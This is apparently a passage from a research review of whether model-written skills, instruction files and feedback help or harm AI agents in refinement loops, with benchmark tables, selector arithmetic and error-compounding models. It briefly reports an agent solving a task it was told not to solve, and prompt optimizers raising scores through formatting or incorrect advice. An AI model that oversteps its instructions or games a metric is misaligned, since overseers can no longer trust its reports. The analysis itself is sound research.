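Agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with the model-written skills than with no skill at all. The models were newer than GPT-5. Li and colleagues looked through some of the agents' records and found other causes for the drop, so the result is weaker evidence that models write poor instructions than it first appears.

In 10 of 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned or opened the skill, so those runs can't show how well the model writes. An unread skill also doesn't explain a score below that of no skill, so something else must have gone wrong in those runs. In one Claude Code case, writing the skill used up the session. The model had already produced a correct result in a temporary folder, but its instructions were not to solve the task.

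Some skills were wrong, however. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The next session ran the script without question and got an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear.

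The benchmark also favours the curated skills. Li and colleagues chose these skills from the top quarter by quality rating and rejected tasks on which they made no measurable difference. They screened the task descriptions for machine-written text but not the skills, so some of the curated skills may not be human-written. *SkillsBench* gives the agent the curated skills ready to use, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that such skills help much less when agents must pick them out from irrelevant ones.

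The size of the harm is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that the average effect of model-written skills was only −1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The models were different, and so were some of the tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks shared by the current set of 87 and an earlier set of 86, and notes that some of the shared tasks had changed.

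Other studies found no harm. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) put model-written skills directly into the prompt, so the agent could not overlook them. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the skills made no significant difference, and a control text of the same length did about as well.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written skills helped, though less than human-written ones. It gave the same agent skills from different sources, so that only the skills varied. The agent succeeded on 10% of attempts with no skill, 30% with skills that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had written in a single pass, and 75% with skills that people had written. The best method of producing skills with a model closed about 45% of the gap between no skill and the human-written ones. The comparison favours people, because the benchmark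 kept only tasks that an agent could solve with the human-written skill and usually failed without one.

These studies make it hard to say that model-written instructions generally do harm. But in direct comparisons, guides that people wrote or chose did much better.

As in the cat experiments, length is a poor explanation. In *SkillsBench*, the longest skills added only 0.7 points while shorter ones added 14.5 to 21.5, but the longest group had five tasks, and different tasks had different skills. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared versions of the same skills on 40 tasks. On a small model, the success rate was 42.5% with the original skills, 44.2% with versions shortened by a program, and between 29.2% and 37.5% with versions rewritten by a model. With no skill, it was 26.7%. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, but the pattern suggests that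 a model's rewording may do more harm than cutting words, which seems to do little.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and which tools to use. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had supplied such a file. Each agent attempted every task once without the file, once with a file its own model had written, and once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the code passed all the tests.

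| Agent program and model | No file | Model-written | Developers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about 4 percentage points, which Gloaguen and colleagues report as 7%, relative to the lower figure. The evidence for this difference is modest, because its p-value is .038 and it was the only one of four comparisons below .05. Neither kind of file gave significantly different results from having no file. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects with no developers' file, the model-written files again made almost no difference.

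The agents did follow the files. For instance, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The length of the file had no clear effect, a stronger model did not reliably write a better file, and changing the prompt for writing the file made no consistent difference. That last result is weak evidence that a better prompt would not have fixed the problem in the cat example, although both prompts asked for a general guide and neither asked for a correction.

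Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere in the project. They deleted all the other documentation after the model had written its file, then ran three of the four agents again. The model-written files now raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The same text had become useful because the agents could no longer find the information elsewhere.

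They also compared task descriptions. For the popular projects, people had written the original bug reports. A model wrote new versions after seeing the actual fix, with orders not to give the solution away. With no instruction file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0% of the tasks from the original descriptions and 70.8% from the new ones. Qwen3-30B-Coder went from 30.3% to 46.9%.

This shows that a model can write more useful instructions than people when it has information about what has to change. The comparison isn't fair, though, because people wrote the original reports for other developers, and the new ones may include hints about the fix. GPT-5 may have kept describing the cat because nobody clearly asked for corrections, or because it couldn't identify what was wrong with the drawing.

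## Second view: the loop lacks a reliable check

According to the second view, the main problem with AI-led loops is that a model unable to identify what is wrong with a drawing also can't tell whether a revision has fixed it. Mediocre instructions do little damage as long as a reliable check rejects the bad revisions, but the AI-led chains in the cat experiments had no such check. In the main condition, GPT-5 chose between two drawings by reading their SVG code, and it was prompted to answer with a single number and no explanation.

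An external check is a signal of quality other than the looping models' own opinion. It can be a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one), a measurement or a person's judgement. If the second view is correct, loops in which models write the guidance should improve with such a check and stall or decline without one. Yang and colleagues assume something similar in their survey of self-improving models. They consider continuous evaluation essential for stable progress, and still call a system self-improving if an outside verifier does the checking.

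### How accurate the selector has to be

A small calculation shows how much depends on the selector. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from the experiments. Suppose a revision improves the work with probability p, by an amount g, and otherwise harms it by an amount h. Without a selector, the expected change per round is

pg − (1 − p)h

If 40% of revisions help and the other 60% hurt, and a good revision gains as much as a bad one loses (g = h = 1), the expected change per revision is .40 − .60 = −.20, so the work gets worse on average.

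Now add a selector that makes the right choice with probability a. It keeps a helpful revision with probability a and a harmful one with probability 1 − a, and a rejected revision changes nothing. The expected change becomes

apg − (1 − a)(1 − p)h

| Selector | Gain from helpful revisions | Loss from harmful revisions | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .40 | .60 | −.20 |
| a = .5 | .20 | .30 | −.10 |
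| a = .6 | .24 | .24 | 0 |
| a = .8 | .32 | .12 | +.20 |
| a = 1 | .40 | 0 | +.40 |

Even choosing by coin toss (a = .5) halves the decline, because it rejects half of the revisions, good and bad alike. To stop the decline in this example, the selector has to be right 60% of the time. In general, the break-even accuracy is (1 − p)h / (pg + (1 − p)h), or simply 1 − p when g and h are equal. A selector that always kept the old version would also be right 60% of the time here, and the work would never change, so a selector has to be right more often than that before the loop gains anything.

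The accuracy the selector needs depends on the quality of the instructions. If 70% of revisions help, the break-even accuracy falls to .3, and even choosing by coin toss gains .20 per round. A weak selector may therefore go unnoticed when the instructor is good. A perfect selector can prevent a decline but can't supply corrections, so it gains only pg per round, which is close to nothing if the instructor rarely asks for the right change.

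The calculation assumes that p and a stay the same, which is unlikely over fifteen rounds. As the work gets better, fewer changes will improve it, and the remaining differences become harder to judge. Contextual drag, the tendency of a model to repeat the kind of error it has just been shown, would also lower p.

A bigger problem is that when the same model is both instructor and selector, it may miss the same faults in both roles, so the selector may be worst at catching the mistakes that the instructor makes. The selector might keep 90% of the helpful revisions but reject only 30% of the harmful ones. With p = .4, it would be right 54% of the time, better than a coin toss, but the expected change would still be .36 − .42 = −.06.

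### Models that check their own answers

Much of the evidence on whether models can do this job comes from research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and answers again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested models on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA). The models had at most two rounds of self-correction.

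The procedure had two versions. In one, an answer key stopped the process as soon as the model had the right answer. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
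| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. With the key, the model kept every right answer and retried every wrong one, so the results looked better than they would with any real check. Under this rule, even blind guessing would raise scores on multiple-choice questions. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

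The wording of the review request affected the scores but did not produce a gain. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. With the same wording, the score of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5%.

Adding more copies of the model didn't provide a good check either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

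Huang and colleagues also questioned Self-Refine's result on a sentence-writing task. Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 for one model, but their opening prompt explained the task less fully than the feedback did. With a more informative opening prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The earlier gain apparently came from the feedback supplying information that the opening prompt had left out.

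All of these models are now obsolete, and later results are better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five newer models one chance to revise their answers without outside feedback. Taken together, the models improved on every benchmark, but the size of the improvement varied widely by task.

Stav and colleagues report how often a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one and the reverse. We can calculate p from these figures because each such change gains or loses exactly one correct answer. The selected rows below show the range. SAT is a kind of logic puzzle, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and HLE is an exam with expert-level questions.

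| Task and model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Helpful share (p) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | .94 | +30.4 |
| BBEH, open answers, DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.1% | 2.4% | .85 | +11.7 |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 8.5% | .56 | +2.5 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.75% | 13.25% | .49 | −0.5 |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Mistral Large | 8.5% | 9.75% | .47 | −1.25 |

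In a SAT puzzle, the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding the right values is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. On these puzzles, the models hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and on average they removed about two thirds of their errors. Across the problem types in BBEH, the gain was also larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of .65), although other models rated how easy that was.

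These results support the second view, but they also show that a reliable check doesn't have to be external, since nobody outside the loop checked the SAT answers. A model can reliably check its own work on some tasks, but not when copying a picture of a cat, because there is no formula for testing whether the ears are too tall.

One of the tasks Stav and colleagues used was Codenames, a word game with no clear right answer in which the model gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result (0.889, down from 0.990). The other four models improved, so this is a weakness of one model in one game. Still, a model that changes nearly everything when asked to reconsider needs a good selector to choose between the old and new versions. The study also tested only a single revision, and no long texts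 or code, so it provides little evidence about what happens by round fifteen.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct themselves better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li, who found that weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors, apparently because the errors that stronger models still make are harder. Stav and colleagues' figures only partly fit this finding. On the open-answer problems in BBEH, the strongest model, Gemini Pro, fixed about 9% of its errors, while the others fixed between 14% and 24%. On HLE, Gemini Pro's rate was in the middle.

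*AhaPro* (2026) points out that a model may also fail to improve because it never finds a better answer, or because it finds one and doesn't adopt it. These causes are easy to confuse, but a better selector would help only in the second case. The first requires better ideas or better instructions, and *AhaPro* cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning more successfully once they knew where the error was. A comment such as "The ears are too tall" helps the generator in the same way, by locating the error.

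Another way to stop a decline is to reduce the harm from each revision. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that when a model rewrote a whole answer to fix one fault, it often broke requirements that the old answer had met. His system checks each requirement separately and changes only the parts that fail. A program counts the characters, because models are bad at it. A model that compared the results preferred the revised answers to the first ones 64.24% of the time. The system's own evaluation scored only 11,686 of 30,000 answers (about 39%) higher after revision, but the rest include ties, so this is not an estimate of p.

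### GPT-5 as a judge of the drawings

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-5 can tell good drawings from bad ones. They showed it the reference picture and the rendered drawing side by side and had it rate the drawing on the same 1-to-7 scale the human evaluators used. It gave 2,700 ratings, three for each of 900 drawings, the same number of drawings as in the two main conditions.

On average, GPT-5's ratings were 2.08 points higher than people's. People's ratings averaged a little over 2 ("mostly dissimilar"), so GPT-5's probably averaged a little over 4 ("moderately similar"). Higher ratings alone wouldn't make GPT-5 a bad selector, since adding two points to every drawing's rating doesn't change which of two drawings is rated higher.

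More seriously, GPT-5's ratings didn't reflect the difference people found between the two kinds of chain. Across all rounds, people rated the human-led drawings 0.68 points higher than the AI-led ones. GPT-5 rated them 0.06 points lower, which is no measurable difference. In the early rounds, when people rated the two almost equally, GPT-5 rated the AI-led drawings 0.34 points higher.

If "early" means rounds 1 to 3, and every group of three rounds counts equally, these figures roughly imply that GPT-5's ratings of the two kinds of drawing differed by only about 0.01 points over the remaining twelve rounds. The human-led drawings caught up in GPT-5's ratings but never moved ahead, whereas they finished a full point higher in people's ratings.

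Hu and colleagues describe the early difference as a preference for the model's own outputs. But GPT-5 wrote the code for both kinds of drawing, and only the author of the instructions differed. GPT-5 need not have recognised anything as its own work. It may look for the same details, such as whiskers, stripes and shading, when it rates a drawing as when it describes one, while people may care more about the overall shape. Ratings from Claude or Gemini would help to separate these explanations. If those models also preferred the drawings made from GPT-5's instructions, the cause would be a preference that models share rather than a preference for one's own work.

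Using a different model as the selector could help if GPT-5 favours its own work, but it would help much less if models share the same blind spots. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* compares the problem to an old finding that programs written by separate teams for the same job fail together far more often than chance predicts. Researchers have found the same in code written by different models, and the models in that study also tended to fail on the same items, so a second model is a less independent check than it looks.

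The ratings are only indirect evidence of how well GPT-5 works as a selector. As an evaluator, it rated one picture at a time, but as a selector it compared two versions of the same drawing and, in the main condition, had only their code. Comparing two versions may be easier than giving a score, and reading the code is probably harder than looking at the picture. GPT-5 also served well enough as selector when people wrote the instructions, which is evidence against the second view because it means its choices can't have been useless in every setting.

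### Feedback Descent

Feedback Descent, Lee and colleagues' method that produced usable corrections to SVG drawings, relies on a model's judgement but does more to make it consistent. In each round, the judge, GPT-5-mini, compares the best drawing so far with a new candidate, then repeats the comparison with the drawings in the opposite order. If the verdicts disagree, it tries again, up to three times, and the comparison is void if there is still no consistent winner. The candidate replaces the best drawing only if it wins, but the generator keeps the judge's comment either way.

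The judge both writes the instructions and chooses between the drawings, so its comments and choices at least rest on the same comparison. Swapping the order of the drawings guards against a judge that tends to pick whichever comes first, but not against one that judges quality poorly, since it will make the same bad choice in either order.

After five rounds, the refined drawings beat directly prompted ones more often when the loop had started from drawings made without the judge's scoring guide. With that start, they won every comparison in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style, and their lowest win rate was 83.3%. When the loop started from the best drawings a model had made using the guide, they won every comparison in 13 of 20 combinations. Their lowest win rate was then 50%, no better than chance, for a city skyline in the style of an ink wash painting. Since GPT-5-mini also decided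 these final comparisons, the win rates show only that the loop can produce drawings its own judge prefers.

Lee and colleagues also used the method to design drug-like molecules, this time with an outside check. A docking program estimated how strongly each molecule would bind to a protein, and the score combined this estimate with a measure of how drug-like the molecule was. They ran the full method and three reduced versions on six proteins.

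| What the generator received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| Nothing (many separate attempts, best one kept) | 8.13 |

The full method matched the best molecules in a database of about 260,000, which averaged 9.89. All four versions used the same docking program to decide which molecule was better, so the check was equally reliable in each. Yet without proper comments, the loop hardly did better than separate attempts. Results varied widely between proteins, and on one of them the version that received only "better" or "worse" came close to the full method. Still, the results suggest that a reliable check isn't enough and that the content of the guidance matters too, as the first view holds.

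The comments in this experiment were also unusually well informed, because they drew on calculated chemical properties, known compounds and detailed docking results. A model commenting on a picture of a cat has only its own impression of the picture. The docking score is itself a prediction, so a high score doesn't show that a molecule would work as a drug.

In the version of Feedback Descent that Hu and colleagues tested, human ratings stayed flat (r = −.08). This version differed from the original method by using a separate instructor, and they also describe neither the original's second comparison in the opposite order nor its growing collection of comments. The human evaluators may also have been looking for things the selector did not notice, as the ratings from GPT-5 suggest.

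The control may not test the method fairly, because in both printed examples the selector reported seeing no drawings and picked the first as a placeholder. A problem with how the selector received the drawings or read its prompt is a more likely cause than broken files, since only 4 of the 150 drawings in this condition were unusable and two should rarely appear in the same comparison. A selector that always picked the first option would not be checking the drawings. Depending on their order, the loop would either keep returning to the older drawing or always accept the newer one. Hu and colleagues' data should show how often the selector picked a placeholder.

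### Prompt optimizers

The clearest success for model-written instructions comes from programs that improve prompts automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known one. In it, a model revises instructions for a model round after round, and the results get better.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and a set of tasks whose answers it can score. In each round, it takes a prompt from its pool and tries it on a few tasks. A model then reads a record of the attempts, including the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message. It works out which parts of the prompt caused the problems and writes a new prompt. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it if the score doesn't improve. Otherwise, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate, larger set of tasks.

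To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA keeps the prompts that do best on at least one task, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favoring prompts that lead on more tasks. Always revising the prompt with the best average could trap the search, because every later prompt would inherit the same weaknesses. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

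Lee and colleagues reprint GEPA's scores on test tasks that played no part in the optimization, next to those of the default prompts:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, default | Qwen3-8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, default | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 42.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 52.72 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 51.67 |
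| PUPA (delegating tasks without revealing private data) | 80.82 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 94.47 |

All eight scores rose, by 1.7 to 31 points. Feedback Descent did about as well on the same eight tests, ahead of GEPA in four and behind in four. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

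The prompts that GEPA produces are long. For HotpotQA, it began with a single line that asked for a search query and ended with a page of advice, including a warning not to paraphrase the original question and a list of ways to find the missing information. Much of this advice resembles the instructions that GPT-5 wrote for the cat, at least in its thoroughness. But GEPA made each addition in response to runs that had gone wrong, and it kept a new prompt only if it scored better. It would probably reject a rewrite that lost most of the accumulated advice (context collapse) for the same reason.

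GEPA uses the score to help the model see what went wrong, to decide whether to keep a new prompt, and to choose the final one. An AI-led loop without an external check relies on a model's opinion for all three. This comparison favours the second view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because GEPA's model also gets much better information about failures than GPT-5 did and is explicitly asked to explain them.

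An independent test found a similar benefit. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA on a DeepSeek model. On 250 mathematics test problems, the share of exactly matching answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8% (p = .0047). A hand-improved prompt raised the share by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The test covers one optimization run, so another run might produce a smaller gain.

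Part of that gain came from learning how to format answers, because an optimizer improves whatever the score measures. For example, the new prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches. This helps anyone who needs answers in that form, but it doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics.

The loop can even improve the score with bad advice. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a prompt that did unusually well on a set of logic puzzles. A model had added incorrect instructions to it during the optimization, and they raised its performance. The score was a good reason to keep the prompt, but it wasn't evidence that the explanation behind the prompt was true.

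Gains on one task may not carry over to others. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that a prompt optimized for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another, and *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* cites work in which optimized prompts got worse results on new models. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) introduces a newer optimizer that has the model sort its failures into recurring types before it revises the prompt. It also criticizes most optimizers for choosing prompts by task performance alone and ignoring other kinds of reliability.

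Hu and colleagues did not include a similar check in the cat experiments, but one would be easy to add. A program could measure how similar each new drawing is to the reference picture and keep it only if the score rises, while GPT-5 writes instructions in the same way as before. If human evaluators then judged that the drawings improved, the missing check would explain most of the failure. If the drawings stopped getting worse but didn't get better, GPT-5's instructions would contain too few useful corrections for any check to help. The program's scores would have to match people's judgments of similarity, or the loop would only get better at raising the scores.

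## Third view: the loop carries its own errors forward

Each round of a refinement loop starts from the last round's output, including its mistakes. Suppose the generator fuses the cat's front paws in round three. Unless someone asks for a repair or goes back to the older drawing, the paws stay fused for the next twelve rounds while new errors appear. On this view, results can get worse no matter who writes the instructions, because the loop adds errors faster than it removes them.

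Errors were likely to persist in the cat experiments because Hu and colleagues told the generator to change only what the instruction required. A generator that follows this rule leaves the fused paws unchanged until an instruction mentions them.

Early mistakes can do harm simply by persisting, or they can also make later mistakes more likely. Both count as error compounding, but results worsen over the rounds along a different curve in each case.

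### Errors that nobody repairs

Let e be the chance that a round introduces an error into work that had none. If every round carries the same risk and nobody repairs anything, the chance that the work is still free of errors after n rounds is

(1 − e)^n

After 15 rounds, this is about 74% for e = .02 and 46% for e = .05.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to long tasks and solves it for the number of steps. The chance of flawless work falls to one half after ln(.5)/ln(1 − e) rounds, which is about 14 rounds for an error rate e of .05, 34 for .02 and 69 for .01. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. A difference between two instructors that is too small to notice in one round could therefore matter a great deal after fifteen.

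Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a constant error rate and no correction. The second assumption fits a refinement loop badly, since the loop's purpose is to correct the work. The formula also treats a drawing with one fault the same as a drawing with six, though human evaluators would rate them differently.

### Errors and repairs

Now let r be the chance that a round repairs faulty work. (This r has nothing to do with the correlation r in the results of the cat experiments.) If c_t is the share of chains whose work is correct at the start of round t, then

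c_(t+1) = (1 − e)c_t + r(1 − c_t)

The first term is the correct work that stays correct, and the second is the faulty work that a round repairs. The share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, at

c = r / (e + r)

With e = .05 and r = .20, this is .20/.25, or 80%. The table shows what happens to chains that all start correct, with e = .05 throughout.

| Repair rate | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 | In the long run |
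|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| r = .02 | 95% | 78% | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| r = .20 | 95% | 85% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

With a repair rate of .20, the loop makes new errors in every round but still plateaus at a respectable level. With a rate of .02, it would also plateau, but only after many more rounds than Hu and colleagues ran. Over fifteen rounds, it would look much like a loop with no repair.

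Whether a loop improves or declines also depends on where it starts. With e = .05 and r = .20, a loop moves towards 80%, so the same instructor and generator improve on a start of 50% but decline from a start of 95%. This may partly explain why Javaji and colleagues saw low mathematics scores rise and high coding scores fall, although their coding loops also drifted from the task.

These equations don't specify what determines e and r, but the first two views partly explain it. The instruction "Separate the front paws" is an attempt at repair, while another description of a tabby cat leaves r close to zero. A selector that rejects bad revisions lowers e.

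### Errors that cause more errors

So far, an error has made the work worse without making the next error more likely. The loop is more dangerous when one error does make the next more likely. The classic analysis of this case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded examples of an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tested their ideas on a racing game, among other things, and the game makes the problem easy to picture.

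A human expert drives well, so the recordings show the kart in the middle of the road. The program learns what to do there and makes a mistake with a small probability e. One mistake takes the kart to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. The program has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it somewhere even less familiar.

In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Over T steps, a mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. If the risk is the same at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

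e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

For T = 15 and e = 0.02, that is 2.4 wrong steps, compared with eT = 0.3 if one mistake didn't lead to another. Ross and Bagnell's bound also covers risks that differ between steps. When each step costs at most 1, it limits the learner's extra cost, compared with the expert's, to T²e. Because T is squared, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra cost.

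Such growth does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but later must rely on its own previous prediction instead. With an error rate of 2%, their formula gives about 2.0 expected mistakes in 15 steps and 6.5 in 30.

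Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the expert gives advice:

1. The expert drives, and the program learns from the recording.
2. The program drives, and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the right action.
4. The program trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

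The program now has examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, the extra loss grows in proportion to uTe, plus a constant, rather than with the square of T. Here e is the error rate on the situations the program gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the expert can bring the kart back within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a single wrong turn ruins the rest of the race, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

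A person in a human-led chain resembles the expert in step 3, because they look at the drawing the loop has produced, with its fused paws, and say what to do next. An instructor that describes the reference picture again is more like a recording of perfect driving, which is little help to a kart that has already left the road. The condition about u also applies here, since guidance can stop errors from building up only if the damage is still repairable when the person sees it.

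The analogy fails at step 4. DAgger trains the program on the expert's advice, so the program can eventually drive alone. A refinement loop doesn't change the generator's weights. An instruction in round five may separate the paws, but the generator is just as likely to fuse them again in round six, so someone has to keep watching. A selector in the loop can also go back to the previous version, which the kart can't do. The quadratic bound therefore explains how a loop could get worse at an increasing rate, but it doesn't predict that the cat drawings would.

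### What a wrong draft does to the next attempt

Language models make more errors of a certain kind after reading errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on up to eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. All were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model attempted problems from scratch and also with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. When wrong solutions were included, Cheng and colleagues asked the model to check each one step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

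The wrong drafts were realistic, because they came from the three open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) that did best on each task. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which these three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 653 of 1,362 in the Game of 24, a number puzzle. Because of the cost, they ran the commercial models only on the mathematics tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

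| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
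| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its correct answers on AIME 2024 when it saw one wrong draft. GPT-5 dropped only 0.6 points there, or one answer in 160 (16 attempts at each of ten problems), but it dropped about 6 points on two of the other three competition sets.

Wrong drafts don't always hurt. On problems from another competition, HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 21.9% without a draft and 27.0% with two wrong ones, possibly because a wrong solution can still contain useful steps. The choice of problems also matters, because the test used ones that good models sometimes get wrong. Every draft in the test was wrong, but in a real loop some would be right, and Cheng and colleagues found that right drafts generally help.

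Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out whether the models were following the wrong drafts or merely doing worse. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes (adding, removing or relabelling a point) needed to turn one tree into the other.

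In an invented example with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might be (6 + 2) × 4 − 3, which makes 29. The attempt (6 − 2) × 4 + 3 makes 19. Its tree has the same shape as the draft's but two operations are changed, so the distance is 2. The correct answer, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), has a differently shaped tree and is further from the draft. A model that adjusts the draft will tend to try the nearby answers first.

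The models gave answers closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. They reused part of its structure without copying it outright. An answer similar to the draft isn't necessarily wrong, but in this puzzle the way to the right answer may well begin with a different structure.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Telling the model that the draft is wrong is not a reliable remedy. Cheng and colleagues did this in the prompt and also warned the model against copying the answer. Scores on most tasks still fell well below those without a draft, and answers in the Game of 24 still resembled the draft. The exception was a test of general knowledge, where there is less reasoning to imitate.

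They also looked separately at the attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models largely recovered in these cases, and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did not. On AIME 2024, it got 28.5% right after correctly rejecting the draft, compared with 17.5% over all attempts with a wrong draft and 51.9% with none. (The comparison is rough, since selecting these attempts also changes the mix of problems.)

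This matters for the second view because it limits what a check can do. A test can catch a bad version and keep it out of the final result, but if that version stays in the prompt, it may still influence the next one.

Cheng and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B refine its own answers repeatedly. The model wrote its first answer from scratch, and on each later attempt it revised its previous output, right or wrong. Averaged over 16 runs, accuracy gradually declined. When they instead had the same model produce separate answers and took the most common one, accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers.

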